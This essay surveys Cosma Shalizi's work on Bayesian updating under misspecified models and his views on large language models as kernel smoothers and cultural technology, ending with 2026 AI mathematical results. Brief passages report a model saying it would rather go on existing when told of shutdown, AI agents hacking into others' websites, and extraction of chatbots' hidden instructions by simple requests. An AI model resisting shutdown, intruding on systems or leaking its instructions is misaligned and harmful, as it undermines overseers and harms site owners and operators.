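Suppose somebody watches a fair coin but allows only two possibilities, a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads, and thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If 100 flips give 55 heads and 45 tails, the surplus of ten heads makes the odds 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of 3/4, even though the coin is fair. More than a third of runs of 100 flips have a surplus of at least ten heads or ten tails. The observer correctly gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, but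 gives it 0.74999 after these 100 flips.

Shalizi gave a similar example with bell curves in *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009). His imaginary Bayesian also starts with the right prediction, but then swings between being nearly certain that the average is +1 and nearly certain that it is −1, when the true average is 0. In an update, he added that no sensible Bayesian statistician would be so foolish, because a glance at the data would show that the model was wrong. He objects that checking the model in this way is not part of Bayesian updating.

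In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi worked out what happens in general. Earlier theorems mostly assumed that the truth was among the hypotheses or that the observations were independent, and he needed neither assumption. Let h(θ) be the rate at which hypothesis θ falls behind the truth in predicting the data, measured as the average loss in log-likelihood per observation, and let h* be the lowest rate that any hypothesis on the list can approach. Under suitable conditions, the weight on θ after t observations is roughly its initial weight times

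e^(−t(h(θ) − h*)).

Updating therefore favours the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. But the exponent contains only the difference h(θ) − h*, so the weights don't show how wrong even the best hypothesis is. In the coin example, h(θ) is the same for both hypotheses, about 0.14 per flip. Which one has more weight depends on chance and can keep changing forever.

Having only false hypotheses sometimes does little damage. Shalizi's main example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are all finite-order Markov models, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. If a model uses only the last twenty symbols and all of them are 1s, they don't determine whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. The same problem arises for any fixed number, so every hypothesis is false. But models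 that use more symbols can come as close to the truth as one likes, and Bayesian updating shifts weight towards them.

### Checking the model

Shalizi's fullest statement on Bayesian reasoning is *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), written with Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician and leading Bayesian. The paper defends Bayesian methods but rejects the usual account of why they work, in which scientists learn by updating the probabilities of rival theories. Gelman and Shalizi say everyone knows that every model used in social science is false. In their view, Bayesian calculation is valuable because it shows what a model implies, so that people can find where the model fails and build a better one.

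One of their examples comes from Gelman's research on American elections. The first model let each state lean towards one party but assumed that income had the same effect on votes everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that this assumption was wrong. A second model let the effect vary, and the gap between rich and poor voters turned out to be much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

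Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. This check can use the same observations as the updating did. If the coin had a 3/4 chance of heads, 55 or fewer heads in 100 flips would occur about once in 90,000 attempts, so the observer has good reason to reject the favoured hypothesis even without having thought of a fair coin. Around 1900, physicists likewise knew from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, but they had nothing to replace it.

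The paper appeared in a psychology journal in 2013 with five commentaries, none of which defended the usual account. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose work on severe testing Gelman and Shalizi had drawn on, welcomed most of it. But Mayo (2012), in *The Error Statistical Philosophy and The Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, disputed their suggestion that checking is purely deductive. A prediction may fail because of a false auxiliary assumption, such as one about how people collected the data, and deciding that an anomaly is real itself requires an inductive step.

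Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agreed that checks are essential but wanted to complete them with Bayes's rule. He generated data with a curved trend and fitted a straight line. The curve was plain to see, but his numerical check gave a p-value of 0.116, too large to reject the line. When he fitted a larger model that allowed for a curve, ordinary Bayesian estimation clearly found one. The example shows that a poorly chosen check can miss an obvious fault. A step outside the updating is still needed, because Kruschke had to notice the curve before he could add it to the model.

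In their *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi admitted that they had no settled way to decide when a discrepancy between simulated and real data is large enough to matter. They also wondered how an AI system could check for such discrepancies without a "homunculus" inside it to judge whether the two looked alike. Kruschke had suggested that human perception might be a kind of Bayesian inference over a vast set of possible patterns, and they agreed that he might be right.

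### What rationalists can answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has long advised against giving any possibility a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Following this advice would solve the problem for the observer of the coin. Suppose the observer starts by giving a fair coin a 1% chance and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. After the same 55 heads and 45 tails, the observer would favour the fair coin over its nearest rival by about 147 to 1.

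The advice works only for possibilities that somebody has thought of. An observer could consider every chance of heads between 0 and 1 and still be assuming that the flips are independent. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the observer would become ever more certain that it was fair and never learn to predict the flips. Gelman and Shalizi considered adding a hypothesis of "none of the above" but did not accept it as a simple fix. Adding it can greatly change the other probabilities, and the size of the change depends on how probable the data would be if something unknown were true, which is hard to say.

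Shalizi raised a related problem in *On the Certainty of the Bayesian Fortune-Teller* (2009), a dialogue about financial risk. A Bayesian may be unsure which hypothesis is true, but averaging over the hypotheses gives one exact probability for any observable event. The Bayesian can therefore state the chance of a financial crash to any number of decimal places, even with only five years of data. *Uncertainty for a Recovering Bayesian Fortune Teller*, a reply on the economics weblog Angry Bear, proposes reserving 10% of the probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. A 95% interval then becomes an 85.5% interval, since 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. This is suitably modest, but the reply concedes that it requires a list of hypotheses that one is 90% sure includes the true one.

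A more ambitious answer is Solomonoff induction, which many rationalists regard as ideal reasoning. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If the true process is a program of K bits, the combined prediction loses at most about K bits of log-likelihood to it, however much data there is. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and any practical shortcut leaves programs out, which brings back the original problem. Some researchers in the rationalist community have taken this seriously. For example, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and an agent plans for the worst case in the set. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

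Shalizi's objection is a reason not to treat a high probability as a sign that the list of hypotheses was any good. Rationalists knew about this problem, and it is no reason to stop weighing evidence by Bayes's rule. Somebody who allows for only two futures, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which it changes very little, could become nearly certain of either even if the actual future is a third. Many rationalists do the kind of checking Gelman and Shalizi want by recording their forecasts and counting how often the events they called 70% likely occurred. That works for elections and benchmark scores because there are many of them to check. It helps much less with human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts.

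## Are large language models minds or a way of using other people's writing?

Shalizi began a notebook on language models in late March 2023, partly, he says, from fear of becoming technically obsolete. He had programmed neural networks since the early 1990s. After reading the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer several times, he could follow the mathematics but could not see what the step called "attention" was for. Lecture notes by Percy Liang of Stanford made it clear, and he wrote the first part of *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) because he was irritated to find an old statistical technique under a new name. He has kept revising it since.

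### Attention as kernel smoothing

Suppose a statistician has many pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and wants to guess the output for a new input x. Kernel smoothing, which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published independently in 1964, takes a weighted average of the known outputs:

estimate = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σ K(xᵢ, x),

where K measures how similar two inputs are. In a transformer, each x is a vector that stands for a token, which is a word or piece of a word in the text so far. The model multiplies the two vectors by matrices it has learned, w₁ and w₂, and uses

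K(u, v) = exp(w₁u · w₂v).

Engineers call the new vector the query, the known inputs keys and the known outputs values.

Suppose a context has two tokens, with similarity scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the tokens' values are 10 and 0, the output is 8.8. A real model does this to long vectors, using many pairs of matrices in parallel. It then passes the results through a small neural network and repeats the procedure in each layer.

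Shalizi thinks the name "attention" is at best a joke, because human attention is selective and this procedure gives some weight to every token. He later found that Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, and had used ideas from the kernel literature to improve the language models of the time. He also admires the engineering, because able people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like a modern LLM. One of his headings is "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!", and he apologises that his irritation comes across more clearly than his admiration.

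The mathematics is right, but it describes what a model does with the text in front of it. It doesn't show that the model answers by averaging similar passages from its training data. Shalizi's own first sketch of a transformer does work that way, looking for training contexts that resemble the present one and sampling from what came next. He then lists what is wrong with the sketch, including that a model keeps only its parameters, not its training data. The formula for attention doesn't determine what many layers of learned parameters can compute, just as nobody can tell what a program does from the simple logic gates it reduces to.

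### The missing bit of memory

The transformer notebook also classes LLMs as finite-order Markov models, since a transformer has a maximum context length and ignores anything earlier. Such models are very old, and beginners can write one in a first programming course. But nobody could build an LLM by tabulating what follows each context. With 50,000 possible tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts has about 4,700 digits. The network has to treat similar contexts alike, and Shalizi thinks this smoothing is the achievement.

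He illustrates the limits of such models with the "even process" from his 2009 paper on Bayesian updating, a sequence in which 1s always come in runs of even length. Flipping a fair coin and writing 0 for tails and 11 for heads generates it. Predicting the next symbol takes one bit of memory, which records whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. The last 20 symbols are enough to determine that bit unless all 20 are 1s.

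That happens with probability 2^(−10), or about once in 1,000 times. Even then, the model can give the next 1 its correct average probability of 2/3, which loses about a quarter of a bit. Averaged over the whole sequence, the loss is about 0.00025 bits per symbol, compared with the 0.67 bits per symbol that no model could predict. With a context of 1,000 symbols, the probability falls to 2^(−500), so the problem never occurs in practice.

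Shalizi grants that a long context gives a very good approximation. He objects that the model achieves this by adding special rules for longer and longer contexts, which takes far more data than learning to track one bit. He says he has no idea what this implies in practice. The objection applies better to a lookup table than to a transformer. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that fairly shallow transformers can reproduce this kind of one-bit memory exactly within their context. They also found that the shortcuts transformers learn tend to fail on sequences unlike the training data, and Shalizi now cites their paper for that result.

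Newer models avoid the problem by writing intermediate steps into their own context. If a model writes "odd" or "even" after every symbol, the missing bit is always a token or two back, and a tiny context is enough for perfect prediction. An agent that saves notes to a file has a memory that outlasts its context. Dale Schuurmans proved in 2023 that an LLM with an external memory can carry out any computation a computer can. Shalizi has this paper on his reading list and comments that the result doesn't surprise him. The Markov claim is therefore true of the network alone, but it hardly limits the systems people build around one.

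Shalizi did once draw a firm conclusion about what a model could do from its architecture. In 2023 he wrote that people who thought they had extracted a chatbot's hidden instructions by asking for them were fooling themselves. One of his reasons was that the network had no mechanism for referring from one part of its input to another. He had also got ChatGPT to produce plausible instructions for a therapy chatbot that did not exist. After readers objected, he conceded in January 2024 that he might have underestimated attention, but he still wanted to see a case where someone who knew the real instructions had checked the result. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had run such a check in 2023, when they gave models known instructions and recovered many of them with simple requests.

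### Large Lempel-Ziv

If LLMs are only one way to estimate the probabilities of text, other ways might work as well with the same resources. Shalizi would like somebody to try Lempel-Ziv, the family of compression methods behind gzip. The 1978 version cuts a sequence, from start to end, into the shortest pieces that have not appeared before. For example, it cuts *abababa* into *a*, *b*, *ab* and *aba*. Each piece is either a new symbol or an earlier piece plus one symbol, so a long repetitive text takes few bits to record.

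Any sensible compression scheme is also a predictor. If adding one word to a text lengthens the code by 3 bits and adding a different word instead lengthens it by 10, the implied probabilities are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−10) = 1/1,024. Shalizi proposes giving the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm as much memory as an LLM has for its parameters, feeding it the same training text, and putting the resulting generator inside a chatbot. Given enough data, Lempel-Ziv provably compresses any statistically stable source as far as possible. He therefore expects it to predict text about as well as an LLM, though he wonders whether even the whole web is enough data.

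Lempel-Ziv probably can't match a large language model, because it matches only exact repetitions, so what it learns from "the cat sat down" is no help with "the dog sat down". Nobody seems to have run the full experiment of giving it an LLM's training data, and Shalizi was still asking for it in April 2025. The closest attempt he knew of was a 2023 paper by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, in which an LLM compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 8% of its size, not counting the model itself, while gzip, which uses Lempel-Ziv, managed about 32%. But gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, and it had no access to the LLM's training data. A better guide is Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It finds the longest exact match for the current context in trillions of tokens and looks up what came next. It predicted 47% of next tokens correctly in text written by people,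 which is surprisingly good for plain lookup but well short of a chatbot.

### The library catalogue

Shalizi takes his general view of LLMs from the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn. Gopnik calls LLMs a cultural technology, one that changes how ideas pass between people, as writing and print did. On this view, prompting a model resembles searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. Shalizi treats this comparison as approximate because the model generates new text and could not memorise its whole training corpus.

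Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans set out this view in an academic paper in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They write that somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. They hold that LLMs differ in kind from intelligent agents, and that making LLMs larger will not change this. Intelligent agents, they argue, perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and invent new goals. They grant that some future artificial system could do all of these things, since human brains do.

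A month later Shalizi put the case more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Worrying that LLMs will grow into uncontrollable AGI, he writes, makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. In his view, LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they neither reason nor plan. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun's *The House of Intellect* (1959) between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in shared habits, symbols and chains of reasoning. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. Shalizi thinks LLMs have absorbed nearly all the formulas of written culture, from the plots of stories to the layout of scientific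 papers, and so provide intellect without intelligence.

In March 2026 Shalizi made this the theme of a talk, whose slides describe generative AI as mechanised tradition. The version on Three-Toed Sloth's site draws on a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, who estimated how much each training document affects a given answer. When they told a model that it would be shut down, it answered that it would rather go on existing. Shalizi identifies one of the influential training passages as a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. This is excellent evidence of where the answer came from, but weaker evidence that nothing in the model corresponds to a preference, since people also get many of their wishes from books. Grosse and colleagues also found that, for larger models, the influential passages resembled the answer more in theme than in wording, which fits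 synthesis better than retrieval.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald tested the library comparison in a 2024 paper on whether LLMs are more like libraries or librarians. They argue that the comparison can account for most new text, because the words still get their meaning from the people who first used them. It is harder to apply when a model invents a name for something and keeps using it, since no earlier writer gave that name its reference. One explanation would be that the model has something like an intention to refer. Shalizi's first reaction was that this was very unconvincing, though he noted that he should read the paper carefully.

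### Planning, goals and training by reward

Shalizi attributes the apparent reasoning and planning of LLMs to "embers of autoregression", a phrase from a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely, though the decoding was equally easy. A year later they found the same effect, but much weaker, in OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

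Habit and planning can exist together. In March 2025, three weeks before Shalizi's essay, Anthropic researchers reported what happens inside a Claude model as it writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, internal features for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model had represented the final word in advance and chosen the earlier words to lead to it, which is planning on any ordinary definition, though only one line ahead.

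Shalizi also denies that LLMs have goals even in the way a thermostat does, though he jokes in a footnote that an LLM, as a Markov chain, might have the single goal of forgetting its prompt and babbling forever from its long-run distribution. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts to close the gap. A coding agent similarly runs a test, reads the error and changes the program until the test passes. By the thermostat's standard, the agent has a goal, at least during the task. It is harder to say whether it has goals that persist across tasks, as arguments about AI risk require.

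His description also best fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text. In later stages, developers have the model attempt problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training, with no worked solutions to copy, raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Shalizi mentions this possibility in another footnote to *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, where he says that developers can deliberately "tilt" the distribution away from the training text and that he thinks the possibilities are huge.

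Some evidence suggests that tilting is all that reward training does. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models, given a great many attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the reward-trained versions. For long arguments, that finding matters less than it seems to. If a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in 10^15 attempts, which for practical purposes means it can't prove the result. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

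### The mathematics of 2026

The slides of the March 2026 talk, which Brad DeLong reposted from Three-Toed Sloth, conclude that generative AI "is not original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". Within eight months, models had solved several famous open problems.

The clearest test is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition offers up to three ways to be met. The exponential-time hypothesis of 1999 held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so adding some fixed number of variables always doubles the work. Researchers relied on it to show that many other problems were hard, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. According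 to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and researchers then helped improve the presentation.

The model cannot have retrieved this algorithm, because nobody had written it down, and much of the literature it learned from assumed that no such algorithm existed. It may well have synthesised the algorithm from published work. The paper's 92 references range from Stephen Cook's 1971 work on satisfiability to books and articles on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Two companies' models reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that the ingredients were already in the literature. But human experts had the same literature and had not combined those ingredients in 27 years, and we call it original problem-solving when a person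 does that.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a greater achievement but a less clean test, because some of the direction came from a person. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed the checks. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two areas. Mathematicians cannot yet tell which this one contains, because it is so long and rough. Before these proofs, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, observed that AI models were creative in some ways but had not developed conceptually new theories. That narrower doubt is still open. Williams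 raises another doubt, that skill at mathematics and programming may not carry over to planning a wedding.

Barzun's distinction can still hold, but only as a claim about where the ability comes from. His "intellect" already included chains of reasoning. If a machine running stored intellect can refute a hypothesis that a whole field relied on, then calling a system mechanised intellect no longer indicates what it cannot do. Shalizi allowed for such a surprise in a 2025 footnote. He wrote that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish feats beyond any individual mind, and that if large models could do the same, he had no idea what those feats might be, but "maybe we'll find out."

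Farrell's first response to the new mathematics was about credit. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) treated the dispute as an example of the relationship between AI companies and academics turning predatory. The *Science* article had predicted such conflicts between people who produce information and those who profit from distributing it. The cultural-technology view is most useful for understanding these conflicts, and it is no less useful if the models are also good at mathematics.

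Shalizi and Farrell replied more directly in *The Economist* on 28 October, three weeks before the Riemann proof. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), they acknowledge that agents have solved major open problems and hacked into other people's websites, and that this embarrasses sceptics who see LLMs as parrots. They now compare AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great, grown to include much of the world's practical knowledge. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, picks out as the key argument a passage saying that the epic can now narrate itself and act the story out on the world. They still deny that AI is an individual intelligence in the making. But this comparison is less reassuring than the one to card catalogues, because an epic that acts itself out doesn't need a reader to set it going, as a catalogue does.
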